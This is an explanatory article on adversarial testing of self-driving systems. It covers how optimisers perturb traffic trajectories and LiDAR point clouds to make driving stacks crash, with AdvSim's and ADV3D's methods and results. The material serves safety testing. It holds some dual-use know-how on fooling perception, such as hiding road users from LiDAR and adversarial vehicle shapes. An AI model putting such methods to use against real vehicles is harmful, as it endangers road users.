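# Adversarial traffic and LiDAR attacks used to find failures in autonomous driving systems

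## How a driving system works and how it can be made to fail

Adversarial testing of autonomous driving searches for situations in which a self-driving car crashes or drives dangerously. Researchers start with an ordinary traffic scene and use an optimisation program to find changes in how other road users move, or in what the car's sensors report, that cause a failure. Most of this work happens in simulation. The car under test is called the ego vehicle. An adversarial agent is another road user whose behaviour the program optimises to make the ego vehicle fail.

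### The driving stack

The system tested is usually a driving stack, the software that uses sensor data to drive the car. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, divide it into three modules. Perception uses sensor data to locate surrounding objects. Planning predicts where those objects will go and produces a trajectory, which specifies the car's position, heading and speed at each time step. Control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory. Many developers make prediction a separate module, and it can fail independently of the others.

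Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) while a van joins its lane from a slip road. The ego vehicle's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, returns a cloud of 3D points, and a detection network draws a box around the van's points. The prediction module outputs a path that puts the van in the ego vehicle's lane two seconds from now. The planner, which chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, sets a lower speed to open a gap, and the controller brakes.

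A mistake at any of these stages can end in the same collision. If the detector misses the van, the later stages work correctly but act as if the van weren't there. If the box is right but the van is wrongly predicted to wait at the end of the slip road, the planner holds the car's speed and the two paths cross. Even with a perfect prediction, the planner may choose to pass ahead of the van through a gap that is too short, or the controller may brake too late. The car has little time to recover from a mistake. At 10 m/s, it needs 8.3 metres to stop when braking hard at 6 m/s², and every half second lost at any stage adds another 5 metres.

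Some newer systems replace most of the chain with an end-to-end planner, a trained network that maps sensor data to a planned trajectory. The van can also hit a car that uses one of these planners, but it is harder to tell which step went wrong.

### Why waiting for failures does not work

Dangerous events are rare, especially for the best driving systems. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle occurred at a rate of 0.29 per million miles, or one in about 3.4 million miles. The rate for crashes with a serious injury or worse was about 0.01 per million miles. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it used crash reports required by the US road-safety regulator and counted crashes regardless of fault. *Waymo’s driverless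 cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a lower severity threshold, counting crashes that would probably merit a police report. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or one in roughly 780,000.

Public driving datasets are too small to contain many crashes. One of the largest, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, holds a little over 570 hours of driving, or about 11,400 miles at an average of 20 mph. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers on comparable streets have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, so about 0.02 such crashes would be expected in the whole dataset. Near misses are more common than crashes, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) finds that public datasets badly under-represent them too. A tester who draws scenes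 at random from such data will mostly re-run situations that the car already handles.

Driving more miles is a slow way to show that a driving system is safe. *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety with statistical confidence. Waymo has now driven that far, and it announced in July 2026 that anyone can hail its cars in more than ten cities. But a developer who changes the software needs new evidence for the new version, and most developers don't have a fleet like Waymo's.

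### The search in general form

Ding and colleagues describe a scenario x as three sets: the static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the initial conditions of the moving objects, and their behaviour over time. If F(x) is the driving system's response and g is a score for how dangerous that response is, the search looks for the parameters θ of a scenario distribution p_θ that maximise

E[g(F(x))], with x drawn from p_θ.

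Many methods look for a single bad scenario instead of a distribution, and then the expectation drops out. For the van, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take a recorded or simulated scene in which the van merges safely.
2. Fix the set of allowed changes, for instance the van's acceleration and steering at each time step, within limits.
3. Write an adversarial objective, the score that the search will optimise, such as closeness to a collision.
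4. Run the ego vehicle in the changed scene and compute the score.
5. Let the optimiser propose another change and go back to step 4, until the ego vehicle fails or the computing budget runs out.

Whether a collision occurred is a poor objective on its own, because every harmless run scores the same and the optimiser cannot tell which runs came closer to a crash. Researchers therefore use graded scores. A common one is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the van is 15 metres ahead at 5 m/s and the ego vehicle follows at 10 m/s, the time to collision is three seconds, and a change that reduces it to two counts as progress. Ding and colleagues warn that a badly chosen score yields scenarios that are either trivial for the car or too rare to matter.

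Even with a good score, the search returns the worst case it can find without indicating how often that case occurs, so a method that finds a hundred crashes has not shown that a car is dangerous on the road. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish finding failures from estimating risk in this way. Some methods do try to estimate how often failures occur. They make surrounding vehicles behave more dangerously than usual, then use importance sampling, which weights each result by how likely that behaviour normally is.

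The changes allowed in step 2 are of two kinds. A researcher can change how agents move, which mainly tests prediction and planning, since the sensor data is still accurate but the traffic is harder to handle. Or the researcher can change the sensor data itself, for example by adding or displacing LiDAR points, so that the stack responds to road conditions that do not exist. The two can overlap, as in AdvSim (2021), which changes how vehicles move and then re-simulates the LiDAR data to match.

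Developers and malicious attackers can also use the same algorithm for different purposes. A developer has access to the stack and wants many varied failures, but only ones that could happen in traffic. An attacker may know little about the software and needs only one failure, however odd it looks, but has to cause it on a real street with a real vehicle, object or laser. A perturbation that exists only as edited numbers in a file can therefore be a good test for a developer even though an attacker could not use it.

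### How a simulated car moves

If the optimiser could put the van anywhere at each time step, it would find a collision at once by teleporting the van into the ego vehicle's path. Most methods that move vehicles prevent this with a kinematic bicycle model, so called because it treats the two wheels on each axle as one. The model turns acceleration and steering into a path a car could drive.

Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, give a version that takes two inputs at each step: the acceleration a, and the curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. For a vehicle at position (x, y) with heading θ and speed v, the state after a time step Δt is:

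- x′ = x + v cos(θ) Δt + ½ a cos(θ) Δt²
- y′ = y + v sin(θ) Δt + ½ a sin(θ) Δt²
- θ′ = θ + κ (v Δt + ½ a Δt²)
- v′ = v + a Δt

The bracketed term in the third line is the distance covered during the step, so the heading changes by curvature times distance. Under these equations, a car cannot rotate while stationary or slide sideways.

If the van travels at a steady 10 m/s with κ = 0.03 per metre, it follows a turn of about 33 metres' radius. In a step of 0.1 seconds it covers one metre and turns by 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. After 1.5 seconds it has moved a little over three metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. Its sideways acceleration is v²κ = 100 × 0.03 = 3 m/s², which Rahmani and colleagues give as an example of a comfort threshold. The cut-in is therefore brisk, but an ordinary driver could make it.

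At 20 m/s the same curvature would require 12 m/s², which is more than the tyres of an ordinary car can hold. The four equations allow this because they describe geometry and leave out grip. Simulators therefore add limits. Fu and colleagues flag a movement as infeasible if its acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or its curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre, roughly the largest values they saw in recorded driving. But the two limits apply separately, so the bicycle model and both limits still allow a van at 10 m/s to follow a curvature just under 0.3 per metre. The van would be cornering at nearly 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration due to gravity, which no van could do.

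The equations are also smooth, which matters for the search because one can calculate how a small change in steering now alters the position later. Adding 0.01 per metre of curvature during a single 0.1-second step turns the van's heading by an extra 0.01 radians. Two seconds and 20 metres later, the van is 20 centimetres to the side of where it would have been. A kinematic gradient is the derivative of a cost with respect to acceleration and steering, taken through the motion model in this way.

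### Running the test

An open-loop test scores the ego vehicle's plan without letting the vehicle re-plan as events unfold. If a van swerves, the score depends on whether the plan made beforehand runs into it. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle acts, observes the result and plans again, so it has a chance to brake. This makes the test harder for an attacker. It is also more informative for a developer, because Rahmani and colleagues report mounting evidence that open-loop accuracy correlates poorly with closed-loop behaviour. In many closed-loop tests, however, the other cars replay a recording and don't react to the ego vehicle, so one of them may hit it from behind even when it brakes sensibly.

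Researchers usually report a collision rate, the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle collides. Fu and colleagues count a collision whenever two vehicles' outlines overlap when seen from above, so a scrape counts as much as a fatal impact. Collisions on real roads vary widely in severity. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its collisions reported to the regulator, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

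Optimisers differ in the information they need. A black-box search uses only the system's outputs. It tries a change, checks the score and tries another. A gradient search calculates which direction of change raises the score fastest. If the optimiser sets the van's acceleration and steering four times a second for 20 seconds, it has 160 numbers to choose. Testing a small change to each number separately would take 160 simulated drives, while using calculus to work backwards through a single drive gives all 160 derivatives. This requires every component on the way back to be differentiable, and many simulators and driving stacks are not. KING (2022) avoids this problem by steering other vehicles with kinematic gradients alone. Another solution is to search using a surrogate planner, a differentiable copy of the real planner that takes less compute to run.

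Some collisions found this way are unavoidable, so they don't show a failure of the ego vehicle. If the van stops dead across the lane five metres ahead of a car doing 10 m/s, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid it, and if there is no room to swerve, no planner could have avoided the collision. A scenario is solvable if some feasible ego trajectory avoids the collision. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by having a rule-based expert, with privileged information about the other vehicles, drive each scenario, and keeps those it gets through safely. A safe run proves that the scenario is solvable, but when the expert crashes, a better driver might still have avoided the collision.

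### Simulators and recorded driving

A handful of tools and datasets recur in this research:

- CARLA is a simulator that renders camera and LiDAR data in virtual towns, with rule-based background traffic.
- Waymax is Waymo's fast simulator, which starts each scene from one second of recorded driving and models vehicle positions but no sensors.
- MetaDrive is a lightweight simulator that runs either computer-generated roads or imported recordings, mostly for training planners by trial and error.
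- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recorded trajectories and maps from six US cities, sampled ten times a second.
- nuScenes is much smaller, at 5.5 hours in 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, but includes the full camera, LiDAR and radar data.

The choice limits what a study can attack. Waymax cannot test a LiDAR detector, because it has no LiDAR.

### Two questions about realism

The first question is about initial conditions, the positions, headings and speeds of vehicles when a scenario starts. In most recorded scenes, no van is in a position to cause trouble. If the nearest one is 60 metres behind the ego vehicle at the same speed, it needs more than six seconds of acceleration at 3 m/s² to draw level. A researcher can leave it there and perhaps find nothing, move it, or insert a new one beside the ego vehicle. If the researcher moves or inserts a van, the scene is no longer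 one that was recorded in real traffic. It is then unclear whether real traffic would ever have produced that arrangement, and how much realism is lost if it would not.

Another problem is that the adversarial objective can produce unrealistic driving. A driver who merges badly is trying to get somewhere, but if an optimiser steers a van only to minimise its distance from the ego vehicle, the best solution is to ram it. Researchers add hand-written penalties for leaving the road or hitting third parties, and Hanselmann and colleagues state that the choice of these terms determines how realistic their scenarios are. A hand-written score may not produce the mistakes that people make, in which case a planner retrained on the results may get better at avoiding manoeuvres not seen in human driving.

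## AdvSim: changed trajectories with re-simulated LiDAR

Most early programs that searched for dangerous traffic tested only the planner, and gave it the exact position and speed of every other road user. A real driving stack has to estimate these from sensor data, and may fail to detect a pedestrian behind a bus. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches for failures of the whole stack. It changes how a nearby vehicle moves, edits the recorded LiDAR data to match, and runs the stack on the edited data. The search is black-box and needs only the stack's planned trajectory, so it can test any LiDAR-based stack.

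### From a recorded scene to an attack

The scenes come from UrbanScenarios, a set of 5,000 recordings, each 25 seconds long, from several North American cities. In many of them the ego vehicle hardly interacts with other road users, so Wang and colleagues picked the six seconds of each recording in which a different choice by the ego vehicle would most often have led to a crash. To find them, they sampled 100 alternative ego trajectories for each behaviour, such as keeping or changing lane, and counted how many hit another road user, excluding parked vehicles and the vehicle directly in front. This gave them 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation. The collision rates below come from the validation scenes, which are busier than ordinary driving.

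For each scene, AdvSim works as follows:

1. Choose the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle.
2. Sample 200,000 trajectories for it with the kinematic bicycle model, varying its starting state and its acceleration and steering at each time step.
3. Discard every trajectory that leaves the road, hits another road user, or would hit the ego vehicle on the path its human driver actually took. If fewer than 100 remain, go back to step 1 and take the next closest vehicle.
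4. Let the search algorithm propose a starting state and a sequence of accelerations and steering changes.
5. Turn the proposal into a trajectory, then replace it with the most similar trajectory that survived step 3.
6. Edit the LiDAR data to show the vehicle on this trajectory.
7. Run the stack and score the trajectory it plans.
8. Return to step 4 until the budget of runs is spent, and keep the trajectory with the highest score.

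Step 5, called projection onto the feasible set, guarantees that the final attack obeys the rules in step 3, so the objective needs no penalty terms for leaving the road or hitting third parties. However, the search can only return one of the trajectories sampled at the start. In a cramped scene where little more than 100 trajectories remain, trying them all would take hardly longer than searching.

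When AdvSim controlled two attacking vehicles instead of one, the collision rate of one driving system, P3, rose slightly from 32.0% to 33.5%. With five attackers it fell to 26.9%, even though P3's predictions of where other vehicles would go became much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible combinations of trajectories for several vehicles are harder to find when each trajectory must come from a finite list.

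AdvSim sets fairly strict limits on motion. Acceleration stays within 2 m/s² in either direction and curvature within 0.2 per metre. Curvature can change by at most 0.05 per metre each second, so the steering cannot change abruptly. AdvSim also limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². This rules out impossible cornering, which the acceleration and curvature limits alone would allow.

### Removing and adding a vehicle in the point cloud

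A spinning LiDAR fires its lasers in a regular pattern of directions, so a scan can be represented as a range image, a grid in which each cell holds the distance to the first surface in one direction. AdvSim uses range images to work out which points a moved vehicle would reveal or hide.

Suppose a van was 15 metres ahead in the recording, and the search moves it one lane to the left. AdvSim deletes the points inside the van's bounding box. This leaves a gap in the scan, because the rays that hit the van now have no return. AdvSim fills the gap with simulated returns from a 3D model of the street, perhaps from a wall 40 metres away. Where the real and simulated scans both have a return in the same direction, it keeps the closer one, because a laser pulse stops at the first solid surface.

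To add the van in its new position, AdvSim simulates the returns from a 3D model of a vehicle and merges them by the same rule. A ray that previously travelled 30 metres to a pedestrian now stops at the van after 15, and the pedestrian's points disappear. The shadow widens with distance, so a van 2 metres wide at 15 metres hides a strip 4 metres wide at 30 metres. The van can therefore cause a crash without coming near the ego vehicle. In one published example, the driving system's planned path runs into two pedestrians at a crossroads whom its LiDAR could not detect.

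The street model contains only things that don't move. If the van hid a cyclist from the LiDAR throughout the recording, moving the van away reveals empty road where the cyclist was.

The simulated returns come from LiDARsim, a simulator that Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) built from real scans. They drove through each street about three times, removed the moving objects and merged the scans into a surface model. They also assembled more than 25,000 vehicle models from scans of traffic, mirroring each vehicle along its length to fill in the side the LiDAR missed. The simulator calculates where each laser pulse would land. Some reflections are too weak to register, so real scans contain about 10% fewer points than this calculation gives. A neural network learns which points to drop.

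To check the simulator, Manivasagam and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on real scans and tested it on matching real and simulated ones. They measured average precision, which rewards finding vehicles and penalises false alarms, and counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 70%. The detector scored 75.2 on real scans and 77.9 on simulated ones. For 86.5% of vehicles, it either found the vehicle in both versions or missed it in both. The simulator is good enough to estimate how well a detector works overall, but an attack that depends on a single missed vehicle could be a product of the simulation.

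### What the search maximises

The adversarial objective has three parts:

L = l_IL(τ_h, τ₀) + Σₜ l_col(t) + Σₜ c(t)

Here τ₀ is the trajectory the stack plans and τ_h is the path the human driver took. The first term grows as the plan departs from the human path. The second sums the cost of collisions with any road user over the time steps, and the third sums costs for discomfort and lane violations. Wang and colleagues tested combinations of the terms against P3. In the results below, jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a higher value means a rougher ride.

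| Terms used | Collision rate | Distance from human path at 5 s | Sideways acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 8.5% | 4.74 m | 3.09 m/s² | 1.79 m/s³ |
| Human path only | 14.8% | 7.06 m | 3.22 m/s² | 2.31 m/s³ |
| Collision only | 30.6% | 5.31 m | 3.01 m/s² | 1.86 m/s³ |
| Discomfort and lanes only | 9.0% | 5.30 m | 3.52 m/s² | 2.08 m/s³ |
| Human path and collision | 32.0% | 6.63 m | 3.18 m/s² | 2.18 m/s³ |
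| Collision, discomfort and lanes | 30.6% | 5.61 m | 3.44 m/s² | 2.07 m/s³ |
| All three | 29.5% | 6.12 m | 3.33 m/s² | 2.17 m/s³ |

The collision term accounts for nearly all the collisions. Adding the human-path term raises the collision rate by 1.4 percentage points, or about six of 409 scenes, which could easily be chance. The discomfort term makes the ride rougher but doesn't cause more collisions. AdvSim's other experiments leave it out and use the human-path and collision terms.

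The collision rate was much lower, at 13.5%, when the search only minimised the distance between the attacking vehicle and the ego vehicle, the score used in *Generating Adversarial Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the rules in step 3 may explain it. They remove the most direct attacks, in which the van rams a car that is following the human path. The remaining attacks make the planner choose a different path, which may lead into another road user. A collision cost that covers every road user rewards such attacks, while a score based only on distance to the van doesn't.

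### Which search algorithm works best

AdvSim can use any black-box search. Wang and colleagues compared five on P3:

| Algorithm | Collision rate | Runs of the stack | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 28.5% | 75 | 0.06 |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3% | 1,600 | 1.33 |
| Natural evolution strategies | 19.1% | 400 | 0.33 |
| Random search | 14.7% | 100 | 0.08 |
| Bandit gradient estimation | 14.6% | 100 | 0.08 |

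Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores from earlier runs. The model predicts a score for any untried proposal and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The optimiser then tries the proposal with the highest sum of predicted score and a multiple of the uncertainty, which keeps it from using all its runs near the best attack found so far. AdvSim uses 20 of the 75 runs to build the first version of the model.

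The genetic algorithm keeps 32 candidate trajectories and, over 50 generations, produces new ones by altering those with high scores. Natural evolution strategies and the bandit method both estimate a gradient by scoring small random changes. Random search changes one number at a time and makes the opposite change if the score doesn't rise.

Bayesian optimisation performed best despite having the smallest budget, so the unequal budgets don't weaken that result. They do make the other four methods hard to rank, because the genetic algorithm had sixteen times as many runs as random search. Wang and colleagues attribute Bayesian optimisation's success to a search space with few variables and a score that changes abruptly, which makes gradients hard to estimate. Projection probably adds to the abruptness, because two slightly different proposals often lead to the same stored trajectory and the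 same score. In those cases, a small change provides no information for estimating the gradient.

Bayesian optimisation has a collision rate of 28.5% in the comparison but 32.0% in the main results, although both appear to report the same experiment and every other measure they share is identical. Bayesian optimisation ranks first with either figure.

### Results on four driving systems

In this open-loop test, each system received one second of LiDAR data and planned the next five seconds. Wang and colleagues then moved the ego vehicle along its plan and the other actors along their own trajectories, and checked for collisions.

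The four systems were research models:

- IL (imitation learning) is a network that predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly from LiDAR and map data.
- NMP (Neural Motion Planner) is an end-to-end planner that gives every place the car could drive a cost and looks for a cheap trajectory.
- PLT has separate modules. One network detects vehicles and predicts their movements, and a planner weighs up several hand-designed safety costs.
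- P3 (Perceive, Predict and Plan) is an end-to-end planner that estimates which areas other road users will occupy.

AdvSim controlled one vehicle per scene and searched with Bayesian optimisation. The collision rates were:

| System | Within 3 s, original | Within 3 s, attacked | Within 5 s, original | Within 5 s, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% | 8.9% | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 2.6% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
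| PLT | 1.3% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 2.6% | 8.1% | 13.9% | 32.8% |

The average five-second collision rate rises from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of 136%, though Wang and colleagues describe it as over 200% more collisions. The original rates are already very high for scenes that a human drove through safely. The scenes are busy, the planner can't correct itself, and the other vehicles don't react to it.

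AdvSim's main selling point is that it tests perception as well as planning, and its scenarios lowered detection scores. Average precision fell from 81.7 to 72.7 for NMP and from 83.5 to 75.2 for PLT. These scores cover every vehicle within 72 metres ahead or behind and 40 metres to either side, so a fall of eight or nine points is large for a change to one vehicle. The moved vehicle may hide others or stand at an angle that the detector handles badly. P3's score for estimating which areas are occupied hardly changed, from 64.9 to 63.2, although its collision rate nearly quadrupled. A single error can cause a crash while barely changing a score averaged over the whole scene. Wang and colleagues don't report how many collisions began with a missed detection, or how many would still have happened with perfect perception.

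The re-simulated points may also account for some of the change. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt twenty highway recordings in simulation and ran the same driving stack on the real and simulated LiDAR data. Average precision differed by less than five points, but the planned positions five seconds ahead differed by 3.2 metres. The simulated scans lacked the extra returns that occur when one pulse bounces off several surfaces. Adding the real ones, about 5% of all points, made detections agree more closely. AdvSim's attack moved PLT's plans 2.2 metres further from the human path, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because highway speeds magnify differences and AdvSim replaces only part of each scan. The two effects could easily be separated by removing a vehicle, putting a simulated one back in the same place, and counting collisions,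 but AdvSim's published results don't include this check.

Attacks worked best on the system they were designed for. Scenes found by attacking NMP gave NMP a collision rate of 42.2%, but PLT and P3 only about 14% each. PLT and P3 collided less often in scenes found by attacking IL (9.5% and 6.8%) than in the unmodified scenes. Scenes found by attacking P3 transferred best. They gave IL a collision rate of 26.4%, slightly more than the 25.2% from attacking IL directly, so the direct search missed some of IL's failures. A developer can't rely on a library of attacks made against another system, especially a weak one.

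### How many collisions would survive re-planning

About three quarters of the collisions in attacked scenes (88% for P3) happen more than three seconds into the plan. A real car would have re-planned many times by then. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² stops in under two seconds, so many of these collisions may be avoidable if the ego vehicle can respond to new data, though AdvSim's results can't show how many.

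Running the search in open loop greatly reduces the computation it needs. The recorded movement of the ego vehicle doesn't change during the search, so AdvSim can simulate the background once and reuse it in every run. If the ego vehicle re-planned, its LiDAR would follow a different path each time, and the simulator would have to produce new scans for the whole drive. Manivasagam and colleagues had already used closed-loop LiDAR simulation on a smaller scale. They ran an improved version of NMP through 110 scenarios in which a hidden vehicle enters the ego vehicle's lane, and it succeeded in 90% of them. They varied the location, the surrounding traffic, the ego vehicle's initial speed and the moment when the other vehicle appeared, but didn't search for the worst case.

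More recent evidence gives some reason to distrust open-loop scores. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested both ways. Across eight planners, the open-loop collision score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation across seven planners. AdvSim reports both kinds of measure. However, all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little to rank them by, and the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. The correlation might be higher in attacked scenes, where planners differ more.

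Closed-loop testing can also expose failures that open-loop testing misses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop test only scores a planner in situations the human driver reached. In closed loop, the planner's own small errors can take it into situations it wasn't trained on.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested AdvSim's search in closed loop in *SafeBench*, re-implementing it in the CARLA simulator for eight common types of crash, such as running a red light. On average, 62.0% of the scenarios led to a collision, so the search can find failures even when the ego vehicle reacts. Another trajectory optimiser did better, at 73.4%, as did a plain grid search over rule-based scenarios, at 67.0%. The driver was a simple agent that had learned by trial and error in harmless traffic, so the trial is weak evidence about a full LiDAR stack.

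The technical obstacle is now much smaller. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and LiDAR data for the same stack that drives Apollo Go's robotaxis, and that responds to the stack's steering and braking. Running a search like AdvSim's in such a simulator would show how many of the late collisions remain.

### How far the starting state can move

AdvSim changes how a vehicle drives during the scene. To give the search more options, Wang and colleagues also let it change the vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres in each direction, its speed by up to 5 m/s and its heading by up to 45 degrees. It can make all of these changes at once.

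Changing a van's starting state alone can move it about as far as six seconds of the hardest acceleration that AdvSim allows. A van that starts 5 metres further forward and drives 5 m/s faster is 5 + 5 × 6 = 35 metres ahead of its recorded position after six seconds. If the van instead keeps its recorded start and accelerates at the 2 m/s² limit throughout, it gains ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 metres.

The difference is much larger early in the scene. The first of the six seconds is the LiDAR history that the stack receives before it plans. By the end of that second, the starting changes can put the van 10 metres from its recorded position, while acceleration can move it only one metre. Two seconds later the figures are 20 metres and 9 metres, and they become equal only just before the end of the scene.

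The search has even more freedom in heading and sideways position. A 5-metre sideways shift is more than the width of a lane. AdvSim can also start a van at a 45-degree angle. At 10 m/s and within the sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s², the van can turn by at most 0.3 radians a second, so it would need over two and a half seconds to reach that angle by steering.

The limits on acceleration and steering therefore make AdvSim's scenes look closer to recorded traffic than they are. A car could make every movement after the start, but nothing ensures that its starting position, speed and angle would occur in real traffic. Step 3 removes the worst cases, since a van pointing 45 degrees across a narrow street will soon leave the road, but it only checks for the edge of the road and for collisions. In one published example, a bus reverses towards the ego vehicle in traffic. P3 changes lane to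 avoid the bus, and another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. Subtracting 5 m/s from the speed of a slow bus would make it reverse, although Wang and colleagues don't explain how the scene arose.

AdvSim also doesn't report a search that keeps the recorded starting state, so we can't tell how many of the collisions depend on changing it. The collision rate might fall a lot with a recorded start, because the nearest vehicle would have almost no time to get into a threatening position before the ego vehicle plans. Later researchers have tried to keep attacks realistic with learned traffic models or other ways of choosing where the attacker starts.

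### The human path as a limit and a training label

Because of step 3, the path that the human driver took stays free of collisions in every attacked scene. Every scene therefore has a safe trajectory, and no expert driver is needed to find one. A planner that copied the human path exactly would never crash, so all the collisions that AdvSim finds happen because the planner deviated from that path.

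The rule excludes any scene that requires the ego vehicle to do something the human driver didn't. Suppose the human drove past a slip road at a steady 10 m/s, and the search generates a van that pulls out and slows down in front. If a car on the human's path would hit the van, AdvSim discards the scene, even when ordinary braking would prevent the crash. This exclusion is important because an emergency stop is one of the most basic things to test in a self-driving car, and AdvSim only includes one if the human made it.

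In return, Wang and colleagues can add the attacked scenes to the training set without new labelling, using the human path as the correct answer. That path isn't always a good answer, because the human drove it in a scene without the attack. It might pass within centimetres of the moved van, where a careful driver would have slowed down.

After training P3 normally for 80,000 steps, AdvSim trained one copy for 10,000 more steps with its adversarial scenes and another with difficult scenes from real recordings. The collision rate on attacked scenes fell from 32.0% for the original P3 to 17.7% with AdvSim's scenes and 21.1% with the real ones. The real scenes therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement without any adversarial search. The remaining 3.4 points amount to about 14 of 409 scenes. On unmodified scenes, the two copies had nearly the same collision rate, 7.3% and 7.0%, compared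 with 8.5% before the extra training.

Even the fall to 17.7% may overstate the gain, because Wang and colleagues generated the attacks before the retraining and did not search for new ones against the retrained P3. Attacks designed for one network tend to be less effective against another. PLT, for example, crashes in only 22.2% of the scenes designed for P3, although it performs worse than P3 on unmodified scenes.

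Scenes designed for the other systems are a fairer test because they don't target the old P3. Retraining with AdvSim's scenes reduced P3's collision rate from 14.0% to 11.6% on NMP's scenes, from 13.1% to 10.8% on PLT's, and from 6.8% to 5.3% on IL's. These gains are much smaller, and it is unclear how much of them came from the attacks without results for the copy trained on difficult real scenes.

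## Attacks on LiDAR data: vehicle shapes, false returns and falsified position

AdvSim moves a vehicle and then edits the LiDAR data to match. Researchers can also leave the recorded traffic unchanged and alter only the LiDAR data. They have done this by changing a vehicle's shape, firing lasers at the sensor to add or hide points, and falsifying the position estimate that a car uses to correct its scans. The importance of the results depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and controls.

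### Changing the shape of a vehicle

*ADV3D* (2023) describes a search for vehicle shapes that make a driving stack perform badly. Researchers at the self-driving company Waabi changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle but not its movement, which is what developers usually vary in simulated vehicles. They ran the whole stack in closed loop, using LiDAR data simulated from models of real streets.

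The search needs a way to describe a vehicle with a few numbers. The researchers took a large set of computer models of cars, vans and pick-up trucks and placed each one in a 3D grid. For every grid point they recorded the distance to the vehicle's surface, with opposite signs inside and outside, up to a maximum. This gives each vehicle a long list of distances, Φ. Principal component analysis then finds the main ways in which the lists differ, so that a short code z can stand for a whole vehicle:

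z = Wᵀ(Φ − μ)

Here μ is the average list and the columns of W are the main directions of variation. To turn a code back into a shape, the program computes Wz + μ and draws a surface wherever the distance is zero.

To keep shapes realistic, the search restricts each number in z to the range between the lowest and highest values among the original models. These limits apply to each number separately, so the search can combine extremes that no real vehicle combines. One of the published shapes is an unusually short and wide truck, and the researchers report that some others had oblong wheels.

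Earlier attacks moved the corners of a 3D mesh individually. The Waabi researchers also tried this on a single scene. When each of 252 corners could move by up to 20 centimetres, the detector's average precision stayed at 98.7. With a limit of one metre, it fell to 46.6, but the mesh looked nothing like a normal vehicle. ADV3D's shape reduced average precision to 50.3 and stayed much closer to real shapes, with a difference score of 0.18 compared with 0.80 for the one-metre mesh. The comparison favours ADV3D because the researchers chose a scene in which its attack was strong.

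#### What the search found

The adversarial objective adds up errors from the whole stack during a run:

Σₜ [ℓ_det(t) + λ_pred ℓ_pred(t) + λ_plan c_plan(t)]

The first term rises when the detector assigns lower confidence to real vehicles, draws their boxes inaccurately or reports vehicles that aren't there. The second is the distance between predicted and actual paths. The third measures jerk and sideways acceleration in the planned trajectory. The two λ values set the terms' relative weights. Like AdvSim, ADV3D uses Bayesian optimisation, here with 100 runs per scene.

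The researchers tested two stacks on 100 highway scenes. Stack A detects individual vehicles, while stack B estimates which areas are occupied. Both use the same planner. For comparison, they also searched for shapes in open loop, with the ego vehicle following its recorded path, and then tested those shapes in closed loop. The last two columns show how the ego vehicle actually drove.

| Stack | Shapes | Detection score | Sideways acceleration | Jerk |
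|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 88.2 | 0.194 m/s² | 0.331 m/s³ |
| A | From open-loop search | 88.3 | 0.207 m/s² | 0.337 m/s³ |
| A | From closed-loop search | 80.1 | 0.265 m/s² | 0.401 m/s³ |
| B | Original | 83.1 | 0.263 m/s² | 0.315 m/s³ |
| B | From open-loop search | 85.7 | 0.279 m/s² | 0.424 m/s³ |
| B | From closed-loop search | 78.8 | 0.308 m/s² | 0.431 m/s³ |

The open-loop shapes hardly affected stack A, and stack B's detection improved slightly. This is probably because an open-loop search fits the shape to the views from one recorded path. When the stack controls the car, the car's distance from the vehicle ahead or its position in the lane differs from the recording, so the laser beams hit that vehicle at different angles. An attack designed for a single frame has this problem to a greater degree, because it only has to fool the detector from one viewpoint.

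In closed loop, a shape scores well only if it keeps causing errors as the ego vehicle responds. The search can also exploit errors that build up. In one example, a tiny city car led the stack to misjudge another vehicle behind it and brake hard. But closed-loop search wasn't clearly better on every measure, as Stack B's jerk rose almost as much with the open-loop shapes.

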